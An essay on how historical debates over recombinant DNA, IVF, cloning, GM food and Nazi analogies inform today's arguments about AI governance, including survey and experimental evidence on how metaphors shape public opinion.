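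In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments. The following February about 140 scientists met, largely behind closed doors, at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They ended the moratorium after about seven months and proposed safety rules, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, issued guidelines based on these rules in 1976. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* says that the conference statement influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories around the world still use.

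Most molecular biologists rejected the comparison with the bomb. Many instead compared their work to the mixing of genes in nature, which they said they were only speeding up. Peter Starlinger, a German geneticist who also campaigned against nuclear weapons, wanted people to separate risks that scientists could state clearly and test from "science fiction–like" ones. Brandt finds this ironic because leading scientists had themselves predicted cloned and redesigned people in the 1960s, and a decade later their successors accused the public of making such things up.

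Science fiction also causes trouble for people who warn about AI. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) complains that sceptics attack the plot of *The Terminator*, in which a hostile AI hunts people down, while serious writers worry about an AI that is merely indifferent to people.

The biologists turned out to be right about accidents. Berg wrote in 2008, in a passage quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), that none of the countless experiments researchers had done in 33 years had endangered public health. The safety record stayed clean as officials loosened the rules over time, so the original danger was probably small, not merely contained by strict rules. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* calls the fears of "Frankenstein-type microbes" "greatly overstated".

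An atomic bomb, however, kills people when it works as designed, and laboratory safety rules do little to stop someone who wants to do harm. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not at Asilomar, and thinks he would have helped the others understand that threat. The comparison with the bomb is still a fair warning about deliberate misuse.

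### What Asilomar left out

Shortly before the conference, a man named Kenneth Quade wrote to Berg from Pembine, Wisconsin. He asked whether laboratories might produce human beings by cloning or in artificial wombs by 1980, and whether some country might be making more people in laboratories than in wombs by the end of the century. Berg answered by hand, "Sorry, but these matters are not the subject of the conference".

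Berg had a reasonable excuse, since the molecular biologists at the conference could say something useful about escaped bacteria but very little about a nation of artificial wombs. But Brandt argues that the conference narrowed a debate that had been going on since the early 1960s. Before the conference, scientists, philosophers and theologians had argued about whether anyone should redesign human beings. Afterwards, Americans argued mainly about how to keep microbes inside laboratories and how much freedom scientists should have. People were still raising Quade's questions in 1977, however, when protesters chanting "We shall not be cloned" took over the stage at a National Academy of Sciences forum on the rules.

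Critics also object that the scientists were judging their own work. *Taking responsibility*, an essay on Asilomar's legacy, grants that this protected their independence in the short run but argues that it eventually made the public distrust them.

Outsiders did get a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council and residents challenged Harvard and MIT scientists over laboratory safety in 1976 and 1977. Public involvement did not cripple research there, though many scientists had feared it would. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that local rules in the Boston area helped the new biotechnology companies to operate, and the area now has the world's densest cluster of them.

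### Asilomar as a model for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, held a conference at Asilomar where AI researchers drew up principles for developing AI safely. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) compared this letter with Berg's and raised the question of whether AI researchers should follow the biologists' example.

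The biologists had an easier task because they did the experiments themselves, asked their colleagues to give up only certain kinds, and had no products on sale yet. The 2023 letter asked companies to stop work they were counting on to win customers, and no leading company stopped.

People draw different lessons from the Asilomar conference. Supporters of a pause on AI can point to the moratorium of 1974. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which argues for regulating AI, cites the decades of successful research that followed as proof that careful controls need not hold science back. Those who don't trust AI companies to regulate themselves can point out that the conference was held behind closed doors. Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, told Michigan Public (2025) that Asilomar had become a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke "in all these different ways". Rice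 University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* promotes his work on the public hearing in Cambridge as a guide to who should govern AI.

Scholars now compare AI with the bomb as well. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. She finds the analogy useful partly because it makes radical proposals seem legitimate. That use calls for care, because comparing gene splicing with the bomb made a small risk of accidents look enormous. AI may well be more dangerous than spliced bacteria, but its critics have to show this with evidence of what AI systems can do.

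### Test-tube babies and *Brave New World*

People linked IVF with eugenics decades before the first IVF baby was born. In 1936, after scientists reported the first experiments on animals, a *New York Times* article quoted in *Use of in vitro fertilization* suggested that believers in "race betterment" might recommend the method for unusually gifted men and women.

Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World* describes a state hatchery that grows people in bottles and sorts them into castes, from clever Alphas down to drone-like Epsilons. When the first IVF baby was about to be born in England in July 1978, Time's *The First Test-Tube Baby* opened with a passage about the hatchery. The editor of the *Daily Express* talked of "baby farms, mass-produced kids". A Los Angeles obstetrician asked who would be responsible if the child turned out to be a cyclops.

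James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, made a more careful argument in 1971. *Pandora's Baby* (Henig, 2003) describes his year-long campaign to warn people where IVF might lead. He expected doctors to perform it routinely within ten to twenty years, and other people to try cloning humans soon after. He wanted the public to discuss this while there was still time. Some scientists said cloned babies were inevitable because science always moves forward. Watson told Congress that this was "laissez-faire nonsense". Tegmark makes almost the same complaint about the heads of AI companies.

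Patrick Steptoe, the gynaecologist who developed the treatment with the physiologist Robert Edwards, answered such fears by saying he was only interested in helping women whose fallopian tubes could not do "their small part". One of his patients, Lesley Brown, gave birth to a healthy girl, Louise, on 25 July 1978.

### How the public came to accept IVF

Gallup interviewed Americans less than two weeks after the first IVF birth. Kiefer's *Gallup Brain* reports that 60 percent favoured IVF, 28 percent opposed it and 53 percent said they would use it if they could not have a child otherwise. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* contrasts this with a 1969 Harris poll in which a majority of Americans called test-tube babies "against God's will".

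Defenders of newer techniques favor the story that the public first feared IVF and then accepted it, because it suggests that people will get used to the newer techniques too. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* uses the story to calm fears of gene editing. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* objects that it rewrites history, and that the public greeted IVF with fascination and approval from the start.

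The polls cannot settle this, partly because Harris and Gallup asked different questions. Gallup asked people to choose between opposing IVF as "not natural" and favouring it because it would give childless couples a baby, which invites a sympathetic answer. Gallup also conducted its poll after the birth, so the results cannot show what Americans thought a month earlier.

British newspapers were friendly to IVF even before the birth. Dow (2018), in *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’*, collected more than 140 articles from the national dailies of 1978 and found most of the coverage positive. Reporters portrayed Lesley Brown as a shy, home-loving woman and her husband, a lorry driver, as devoted to her. The *Daily Mail* had bought exclusive rights to the story, so it had good reason to present it favourably. The coverage gave defenders of IVF a more appealing image than Huxley's hatchery. Dow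 argues that it made IVF look like nothing more than a way to help married couples have children, and that people accepted it sooner as a result.

*A Baby Named Louise* describes how much people did to make sure that the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, would be healthy. Steptoe and Edwards would not implant an embryo until the Browns had agreed in writing to a test during pregnancy and to an abortion if the fetus was abnormal. The newspaper group would pay the full sum only if the baby was not "significantly malformed or mentally retarded". Doctors carried out more than 60 tests on her in her first days. Brown later wrote that it was hard to know what would have become of IVF if she had been born with a disability. The public might have taken her health as proof that the method was safe or dangerous, although a single case could not prove either.

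The fears had lasting effects in the United States. From 1975 the government refused to pay for IVF experiments unless a national ethics board approved them, but it did not appoint the board until January 1978. One American obstetrician complained to *Time* that, without such pressure, an American woman might have been about to have the first test-tube baby. According to The Conversation, federal money was still unavailable for this kind of research four decades later, though a majority of Americans had favoured IVF since at least 1978.

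### Whether IVF led to cloning

By 2003, about a million babies had been born through IVF, and Henig judged most of the early predictions wrong. Families had not fallen apart, and the children were not soulless. But she thought the critics had a point in calling IVF the start of a slippery slope. Without it, scientists could not have tested embryos for genetic disease, taken stem cells from them or tried to clone them. Watson had changed his mind by then. He asked, "Who wants an ugly baby?" when defending the genetic enhancement of children.

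Critics of IVF in the 1970s predicted that it would lead to embryo selection and human cloning. IVF made both possible, because both depend on fertilising or handling eggs in a dish, but it did not force anyone to do either. Parents have since selected among their embryos, but so far nobody is known to have cloned a child.

Public opinion moved just as unevenly. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports on 14 Australian surveys. Between 1981 and 2001, approval of IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 to 86 percent. Approval of donor sperm for lesbian women rose from 7 percent in 1993 to 31 percent in 2000, so people who had accepted the simple case were becoming more willing to accept others. In 1982, 32 percent approved of a woman carrying another couple's embryo. By 1993, 53 percent approved if she did it as a favour,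 but only 30 percent if it was a commercial arrangement. Australians were still making distinctions twelve years after the first survey, contrary to what the image of a slippery slope suggests.

### Copies of Einstein and copies of Hitler

Hermann Muller popularised the idea of mass-producing great men, which he enthusiastically supported. At a scientific meeting in 1959, he said that society would be much richer if it had many copies of people like Einstein, Pasteur, Leonardo and Lincoln. He thought the best of them should reappear "age after age" until everyone else had caught up.

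Opponents also described cloning as copying people, but they used different examples. Anyone able to copy Einstein could also copy Hitler, and The New Atlantis observes that many writers, mindful of eugenics, have suspected that the people most eager to use cloning would prefer Hitler. At the advisory council's meeting in 1970, the geneticist Arno Motulsky imagined a dictator cloning groups of soldiers. In 1971, Kass argued for international controls by asking how Americans would react to 10,000 copies of Mao Zedong. In 1973, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* ran the headline "A City Full of Marilyn Monroes".

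Both the hopeful and the frightening scenarios leave out upbringing. Muller admitted that the copies would resemble one another only as much as identical twins who grow up apart. A clone of Hitler born in 1975 would have grown up without the First World War or the economic collapse that helped Hitler gain power.

The New Atlantis argues that comparisons with Hitler will persuade fewer people as memories of the atrocities fade, and that opponents will then have to explain what is wrong with choosing children's genes. It also takes the hopeful view of cloning seriously, quoting the philosopher Hans Jonas, a critic of cloning, who said that the wish for more Mozarts, "though naïve, is not frivolous".

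Some opponents have shifted their warnings from dictators to parents. They use the term "techno-eugenics" for a future in which parents with enough money buy better genes for their children, without any government ordering it. This scenario is closer to what embryo-screening companies already sell than an army of clones is.

Bioethicists changed their examples in a similar way. *From goodness to good looks* (2022) examines which traits they mention when they write about altering the germline. Health and intelligence have always come up often. Until the early 1980s, a kinder temperament was the third most common example, but since then writers have mentioned looks more often than kindness. The study suggests that IVF, sperm and egg donation, and a greater interest in individual choice encouraged the change.

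A writer's choice of example affects how readers see gene editing before they reach any argument. Making everybody kinder is a project for a whole society, which raises the question of who would run it. Choosing a child's eye colour is a private purchase that most people think worse of, so using it as the example makes gene editing look frivolous. Mentioning only fatal diseases makes it look like ordinary medicine.

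Shortly before the world learned of He Jiankui's experiment in editing embryos to resist HIV, he and his co-authors published an article on the ethics of gene editing that criticised pictures of "discombobulated babies". *Modular Ontologies for Genetically Modified People and their Bioethical Implications* describes several such pictures, including magazine covers on which arrows joined parts of a baby to labels such as "High IQ" and "not ginger". He Jiankui had an obvious interest in making editing look better, but resistance to HIV does have little in common with hair colour.

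### Barriers and speed bumps

A slippery-slope argument is a prediction, but people usually describe the bottom of the slope with an analogy, such as *Brave New World* or *Gattaca*, a film about a society that ranks people by their genes. John H. Evans, who studies the ethics of gene editing at the University of California, San Diego, explains how such a slope works in Oxford University Press' *The slippery slope of the human gene editing debate* (2020):

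1. At the top is an act that everyone approves of, in this case treating a living patient's genetic disease without affecting descendants.
2. Once people are used to it, they are slightly more likely to accept something a little further down.
3. The same happens at each later step, until society reaches a place where nobody at the top wanted to go.

Evans argues that people can safely take the first step down a slippery slope if a clear moral distinction further down acts as a barrier. He says scientists and ethicists had such a barrier for about fifty years, because they agreed to treat patients but not to edit the germline.

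He considers most of the limits that people propose today only "speed bumps". If safety is the only objection to editing embryos, the world of *Gattaca* becomes acceptable once editing is safe. Leaving the decision to parents wouldn't prevent that world, since parents could choose greater intelligence. Limiting editing to health wouldn't prevent it either, because the World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, which could cover almost anything.

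Medical Xpress' *Are we ready?* (2021) quotes an essay in which Evans describes how the barrier against editing the germline weakened. The barrier was easy to defend as long as such editing seemed impossible. When the CRISPR editing tool made it feasible in the 2010s, many scientific groups still defended the barrier, but mostly on grounds of safety, which would only delay germline editing until it became safe. After He Jiankui announced his edited babies, Evans argues, even the leaders of the summit where he spoke implicitly shared his view that editing the germline is acceptable in principle if it is safe.

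The barrier has held up better in national laws than among the British and American scientists and bioethicists Evans writes about. His account explains why those laws may be more fragile than they look, but it does not show that they will fall.

His distinction also applies to the proposals about AI. The two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence, scientific agreement and public consent, are speed bumps, though very high ones. The permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose is meant as a barrier. Speed bumps can satisfy someone who fears only an accident, but someone who objects to machines replacing humanity, however safely, needs a barrier.

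### "Frankenfood"

Paul Lewis, an English professor at Boston College, used the word "Frankenfood" in a letter to the *New York Times* in June 1992, just after the US government decided that most genetically modified (GM) foods needed no special approval. Campaigners against GM food adopted the word. It compares GM food companies to Mary Shelley's scientist, who makes a creature he cannot control. *Der Spiegel* had already been writing about "Frankenstein experiments" in biology since the 1970s.

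Supporters of GM food compare it with ordinary farming. Breeders have altered crops for thousands of years, and since the twentieth century they have also used radiation and chemicals to produce random mutations, a practice that disturbs shoppers much less than genetic modification. Opponents such as Greenpeace answer that the risks of GM crops are still unknown. This objection has weakened as people have eaten approved GM foods for decades without the harm to their health that the nickname "Frankenfood" suggests. However, the objection also concerns effects on wildlife and farmers.

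The words used to describe genetic engineering affect what people think of it. *All Plant Breeding Technologies Are Equal, but Some Are More Equal* cites survey evidence that people are more favourable to "biotechnology" than to "genetic engineering", and compares this to calling the same food either 2 percent sugar or 98 percent sugar-free.

The evidence on whether GM labels affect food choices is mixed. *How labeling of genetically modified foods affects consumers' purchase intentions* found that a GM label lowered people's stated intention to buy by 0.375 points compared with no label, while a non-GM label raised it by 0.46 points. A label stating that a product was 68 percent GM made no clear difference. But *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* found that labels did not change what students chose, even though many of them disliked GM food. People may disregard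 a dislike they express in a questionnaire when they are hungry, or students may care less than other shoppers. Neither experiment tested the word "Frankenfood", so neither can show how the nickname affected sales.

Its effect on the law is just as hard to isolate. The European Union approved no new GM crops for about five years from late 1998, and it requires labels on GM food. But Europeans had other reasons to be nervous, since British officials had assured them that beef was safe before admitting in 1996 that people could probably catch a fatal brain disease from it. In the United States, a federal standard requires companies to disclose GM ingredients. It introduced the term "bioengineered" after 25 years of argument about what to call GM food. Howell, Newcomb and colleagues (2025) note in *Shaping Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods* that officials hoped the new term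 would reduce confusion.

### Which fears came true

The most vivid fears were usually the least accurate. Spliced bacteria caused no epidemic, IVF did not produce one-eyed babies, and no country opened a human hatchery. Predictions of more mundane problems did better. In 1978 *Time* reported that some critics were worried less about hatcheries than about the law, and asked who would be a child's legal mother if one woman carried another's embryo. Courts have since had to decide that question. People seem to be better at foreseeing disputes over a new technology's ordinary use than at foreseeing catastrophes.

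Some rules based on mistaken comparisons were easier to correct than others. The guidelines for gene splicing did limited harm because officials could relax them as evidence came in. The American restriction on funding for IVF research was not tied to evidence in this way, and it stayed in place long after the births of healthy children had resolved the original worry. If today's fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated, it will matter a great deal whether the resulting rules include a way to test those fears against evidence.

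Selected examples from this history can support either side of the AI debate. People who want AI companies left alone can cite IVF and gene splicing, where the alarm was excessive, while those who want the companies stopped can cite thalidomide, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women as safe in the late 1950s and that left thousands of children with severely deformed limbs. These cases don't show how often warnings about new technology are right. To find that out, a researcher would have to list technologies that experts warned about, without first looking at how they turned out, and then count how many of the warnings proved correct.

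Even an honest count of past cases would provide little evidence on whether AI could kill everyone, the worst outcome people fear from it. People can only make such a count if humanity has survived every technology in it.

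## Whether the comparisons inflame or mislead

An AI engineer may not mind a comparison with human cloning, but a comparison with eugenics is an accusation, because it likens the engineer to officials who sterilised people by force and doctors who killed disabled patients.

Critics say that these comparisons inflame, making people too angry to argue and using the victims of past crimes as debating points. They also say that the comparisons mislead, leaving people with false beliefs about AI or poor ideas about what to do with it. These complaints need different evidence, because whether a comparison upsets people doesn't determine whether it is accurate.

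### Caplan's rule for Nazi comparisons

Bioethicists have argued about inflammatory comparisons, mostly with Nazi Germany, since at least the 1970s. The American bioethicist Arthur Caplan complains in a July 2005 *Science* editorial, *Misusing the Nazi Analogy* (republished by Bioethics Today), that nothing stops a debate about science or medicine faster than mentioning the Nazis. He thinks people who mention them often don't know what the Nazis did, and that they have a duty to find out.

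Caplan describes two beliefs behind the killings. The Nazis regarded some people, including the mentally ill, alcoholics and old people with dementia, as a drain on the economy. They regarded others, including Jews and Roma, as a threat to the nation's genetic health. Caplan thinks a comparison is fair only if something like these beliefs is present in the current case.

One of Caplan's examples is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged woman kept alive by a feeding tube for more than a decade. In the weeks before her death in March 2005, members of Congress and religious leaders compared the plan to remove the tube to what the Nazis did to Jews in concentration camps. Caplan answers that the dispute was about who could best say what she would have wanted. Nobody argued that her life threatened the economy or the race, and the Nazi doctors who starved patients to death did not care what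 the patients wanted.

His other example is embryonic stem cell research. Critics compared it to experiments in the camps, arguing that both took lives for the common good. Caplan replies that the camp doctors used prisoners because they considered them racially inferior, doomed to die anyway and expendable in wartime.

Caplan also thinks that careless comparisons wrong the victims by making the crimes seem smaller. If people use the same word for a dispute over a feeding tube and for the deliberate starvation of patients, the word no longer conveys how terrible the starvation was. This objection applies even when someone wins the argument with the comparison and the person accused doesn't mind.

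His test focuses too narrowly on what the Nazis believed. Their experiments would have been just as wrong if they had ignored the prisoners' wishes for some other reason. Carol Levine's essay for the Hastings Center, *Bioethics, Nazi Analogies, and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, quotes a better comparison by George Annas, a health lawyer at Boston University. Asked about testing vaccines on prisoners, he recalled a history, going back partly to the Nazis, of research without consent, oversight or consequences. Annas named the features that worried him without suggesting that today's researchers think prisoners are racially inferior, and anyone can check whether a planned trial has those features.

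Caplan's demand for precision is easier to accept, even for people who want to keep using the comparison. First Things' *That Nazi Thing* quotes and endorses his statement that anyone who sees a similarity must be specific about what it is. It adds that a policy is not evil just because the Nazis adopted it. One reader of Levine's essay points out that Nazi doctors campaigned against smoking and in favour of wholegrain bread.

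Torres meets this demand in an essay on "digital eugenics" by saying what eugenicists and successionists have in common. The comparison with Adolf Eichmann that an OpenAI researcher encountered online is much harder to defend. Eichmann knowingly organised the transport of Jews to their deaths, while the researcher had taken the job to make AI safer.

### Whether to use the history at all

Some historians would go further than Caplan. At an April 1976 conference on medical ethics and Nazism held by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, the Holocaust historian Lucy Dawidowicz said that the Nazi experience could not usefully help people resolve their own dilemmas. She argued that the Nazis' terms had meanings of their own. "Euthanasia" was a code name for murdering people the regime considered racially worthless, and the killings came from a theory about the purity of the *Volk*, the German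 people imagined as an almost mystical whole. A doctor who helps a dying patient to die may use the same word but means something else by it. "Eugenics" causes similar trouble because it has both a narrow and a broad sense.

The history would be useless as a warning if nobody could apply it to anything else. Milton Himmelfarb, a researcher at the American Jewish Committee, told the conference that "if everything is Nazi, then nothing is Nazi," but he was also appalled when people seemed to have forgotten Nazism.

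The same disagreement returned soon after Caplan's editorial. BioEdge's *Debate over nazi analogy continues* reports that James Dobson, founder of the Christian organisation Focus on the Family, compared research on human embryos with Nazi experiments on camp inmates. The *Denver Post* and the local branch of the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, condemned him. MercatorNet's *Forgetting the Holocaust* concedes that Dobson's comparison failed as a debating tactic because it persuaded few people and alienated many. It also cites the reply that embryos feel no pain and leave no grieving survivors. But it finds the view that the Holocaust is irrelevant to such research, which it attributes to Caplan, just as hard to defend. The attribution is a little unfair, since Caplan wrote that Nazi beliefs have little to do with today's debates but ended by asking for care rather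 than silence.

At the 1976 conference, Daniel Callahan, a co-founder of the Hastings Center, suggested a way to use the history without accusing anyone of being a Nazi. He asked which symptoms in a new moral or social trend should worry people. Robert Veatch, who directed the center's work on death and dying, proposed a concern for the *Volk* or a similar collective whose good goes beyond any commitment to the individual. Joel Colton of the Rockefeller Foundation said he would be alarmed if people used a slogan like "strong, happy, healthy America" to justify all sorts of scientific experiments.

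The leading Nazi doctors showed the symptom Veatch describes. Karl Brandt, who ran the programme that killed disabled children, compared the state to a body and people to its cells, which a doctor may destroy if they harm the body.

People can look for the same symptom, putting a collective above the individual, in arguments about AI. Someone who would sacrifice living people so that vast numbers of digital beings can exist later shows it, and Derek Shiller comes close when he proposes that humanity engineer its own extinction. A company does not show it merely by selling a chatbot. Nor does everyone in a movement show it merely because a member has said such a thing, as Ozy Brennan objected when defending effective altruists.

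A critic who checks for a symptom claims less than one who says that two things are alike. *The Nazi Analogy Muddles Our Thinking About Physician Aid-in-Dying in the US* (2021) makes a similar distinction in the debate about doctors who help patients to die, separating cases where the comparison is apt from cases where it can only be used to urge great caution about abuse or inequity. Most comparisons between AI and eugenics belong in the cautionary group, because the people who make them fear what AI companies may do and are not describing an existing programme.

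The history of Nazi medicine has also led to rules that people can apply without mentioning the Nazis. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, which came out of the trial of Nazi doctors, opens by requiring the voluntary consent of anyone who takes part in an experiment. An ethics board can stop a study simply because it breaks that rule.

### The people eugenics harmed

Disabled people have more reason than most to care how others use the word "eugenics". Officials in many countries sterilised disabled people, and some of the victims are still alive.

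When "eugenics" means replacing all humans with machines, the comparison no longer concerns disabled people in particular. They would die with everyone else, and not because anyone had judged their lives worthless. Rua Williams also draws on eugenics to criticize AI writing tools, but at least addresses disabled people specifically.

Child welfare offers a closer parallel with the sterilisation programmes. The FrameWorks Institute studies how to communicate about social issues. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes discussion groups the institute held in August 2023. One group read about social workers who use AI to estimate the risk that a child will end up in foster care. The system relies partly on records of who receives public benefits. Many disabled parents need those benefits, so the system could lead officials to take children from disabled parents more often,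 even if no social worker intends it.

As in the sterilisation programmes, the state would use its power over families, and disabled people would lose the chance to raise children. But eugenicists wanted that result, while here it would be a side effect of using poor data. "Discrimination" describes the harm accurately without implying a motive the social workers lack. If an official defended the system by saying that disabled people should not be parents, "eugenics" would be the right word.

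### Experiments on how people describe AI

Experiments can partly answer whether comparisons mislead people, and recent ones on AI suggest that single words matter less than many critics assume. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and used the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test.

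Most participants read seven or eight pages of ordinary articles about AI, in one of two versions. One version stated that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as who is to blame when AI causes harm and whether it will replace doctors. On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the versions, and on the other it was inconclusive.

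Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, including a claim that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues report the strength of this result as a Bayes factor, the probability of the data if there was a change divided by their probability if there was none. It was about 147,000, which is overwhelming evidence of a change. Participants also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37, but that result is less secure because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading.

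These readers had seen several pages of warnings, so nobody can tell how much the nuclear comparison contributed. The results do suggest that an argument can change people's minds in under an hour, while human-like wording has little effect. The experiment could not detect very small effects or effects that build up over years of hearing the same phrase.

A comparison can also distract people from the point it was meant to make. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 percent of the public agreed and 26 percent disagreed. Among those who disagreed, 36 percent mentioned that other problems, particularly climate change, matter more, which was the most common reason.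 They were objecting to how AI was ranked against other problems, which people can do without denying that AI is dangerous.

Campaigners have started to test their own messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that talk of extinction has not mobilised the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. Some of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to take action on AI, so they were asking what motivates people, not what gives them an accurate picture.

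An older experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, used a more dramatic comparison. People who read about AI as a "Pandora's box" supported it less than people who read about it as "social progress". Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference by themselves. Because the experiment compared a gloomy text with a cheerful one, it does not show whether the gloomy text lowered support or the cheerful one raised it.

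Other researchers ask people for their own comparisons. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected the metaphors Americans use for AI and found that these predict how much people trust and use it. But people may call AI a thief because they already distrust it, so the metaphor may not be what causes the distrust.

A plain definition may help people more than any metaphor. In a pilot survey by the FrameWorks Institute, 250 people read one of five short definitions, all of which described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. Their understanding of AI improved on average, although only 21 percent said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions also made people less likely to focus on AI as something conscious. The institute had also tested seven metaphors in interviews, and these differed in what they implied about intent.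 Comparing AI to an amplifier that turns up the biases in its data suggests that any harm is unintended, while comparing it to a rigged game suggests that the harm is deliberate.

None of these experiments compared AI with cloning or eugenics. The closest evidence on how such comparisons affect opinions about policy comes from research on crime and politics.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) report the best-known experiments on whether a metaphor can change opinions about policy. They gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. Of the students who read about a beast, 74 percent suggested that Addison respond with enforcement, such as more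 police and prisons, compared with 56 percent of those who read about a virus. The others suggested social reforms, such as better schools.

Only 3 percent of the students identified the metaphor as the part of the text that had affected them most, and nearly all the others pointed to the crime figures. In a second experiment, with 253 people, the two texts differed by a single word, and the gap was almost as large, at 71 percent against 54. But when Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved the metaphor to the end of the text in another experiment, it had no effect on which aspects of the problem people wanted to investigate.

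These experiments had no neutral text, so they could not show how much of the gap came from the beast raising support for enforcement and how much from the virus lowering it. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, therefore added a version that called crime simply a "problem". They ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers scored their top two choices from 0 (both reforms) to 2 (both enforcement).

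The main analyses showed no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments. In the largest, which was designed to detect even a small effect, the average score was 1.10 when crime was called a problem, 1.05 when it was called a beast and 1.09 when it was called a virus. The beast group favoured enforcement slightly less than the others, the opposite of what the earlier results would predict. Reading about crime did increase support for enforcement. In the first American experiment, the average score rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards, whichever version people had read.

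The students in the 2011 experiment had written their own suggestions, while participants in this study ranked a list, so it was not an exact repeat. A metaphor may influence which ideas come to mind but matter less once someone can see all the options. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) reported two more experiments in which the metaphors did have an effect. They also found that general opinion about crime had shifted since their first studies, and they stressed the need for up-to-date measures of what people think without any metaphor.

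Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies with a total of 34,783 participants. They left out the 2011 experiments because these had no neutral text, and they included the four by Steen and colleagues, one of whom, Burgers, worked on both papers. They measured each effect by Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary:

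*d* = (average with the metaphor − average without it) / standard deviation

Across all the studies, the effect size (*d*) was 0.11, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person who read the metaphor leaned further toward the metaphor's view than about 54 percent of the neutral group.

The effect was larger when the metaphor organised a whole text than when it only supplied some of the words. For metaphorical words, such as a reporter writing that politicians are in a "battle", *d* was 0.04, which is almost nothing. For metaphorical concepts, such as describing an entire election in terms of strategies for beating an enemy, even without military words, it was 0.22, or 0.11 when the topic was science or education. By this measure, the word "Frankenstein" alone should do little to help a campaign against an AI product, and nobody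 has shown how much "Frankenfood" affected sales of genetically modified food. Tegmark's argument from cloning is more like a metaphorical concept, because it gives listeners a complete story about how people stopped a technology.

The metaphors also affected what people believed more than what they favoured, and Brugman and colleagues found no clear effect on what people intended to do. Even these small figures may be a little too high, because studies in journals reported larger effects (*d* = 0.13) than dissertations and other less prominent work (*d* = 0.05), though this difference could be due to chance.

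Comparisons with the Nazis may be stronger than the metaphors tested in these experiments. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017) reviewed 109 works and found that scholars who analyse real political speech tend to study more negative and extreme metaphors than experimenters do. Experiments that use beast and virus metaphors might therefore underestimate the effect of calling someone a eugenicist.

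A comparison can also change someone's opinion without misleading them. A reader who wants more police after seeing crime described as a beast is not mistaken if more police would help. To test whether comparisons with cloning mislead people, a researcher would have to ask them factual questions afterwards, such as whether American law bans human cloning or whether many people ever wanted clones.

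### What researchers learn from comparing AI with nuclear weapons

Comparisons can mislead experts as well as the public, and experts write the proposals that governments consider. A 2023 survey by Matthijs Maas, which Hatz cites in her review of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, lists several things AI has been compared to, including fire, nuclear fission, the brain, climate change and a first meeting with aliens. Each comparison draws attention to something different. Comparing AI to fire suggests that it is useful as well as dangerous, while comparing it to aliens suggests that it might have purposes of its own.

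Critics of the nuclear comparison say it is not useful because AI is software with thousands of uses, built mostly by private companies, while a nuclear weapon is a physical object with one purpose. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison still has value, because scholars also use nuclear history in ways that do not require a close resemblance.

Comparing AI to nuclear technology can serve as a warning. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, proposing that an international body take control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Scholars conclude that an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. This lesson depends on how governments behave, so it doesn't require the two technologies to be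 alike.

Differences can be informative too. Many writers have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. When they ask why this might fail, they notice that uranium is easier to track than software, so some propose tracking chips instead. That parallel is also limited, because chips give off no radiation and a trained model can leak in a way that has no real nuclear equivalent.

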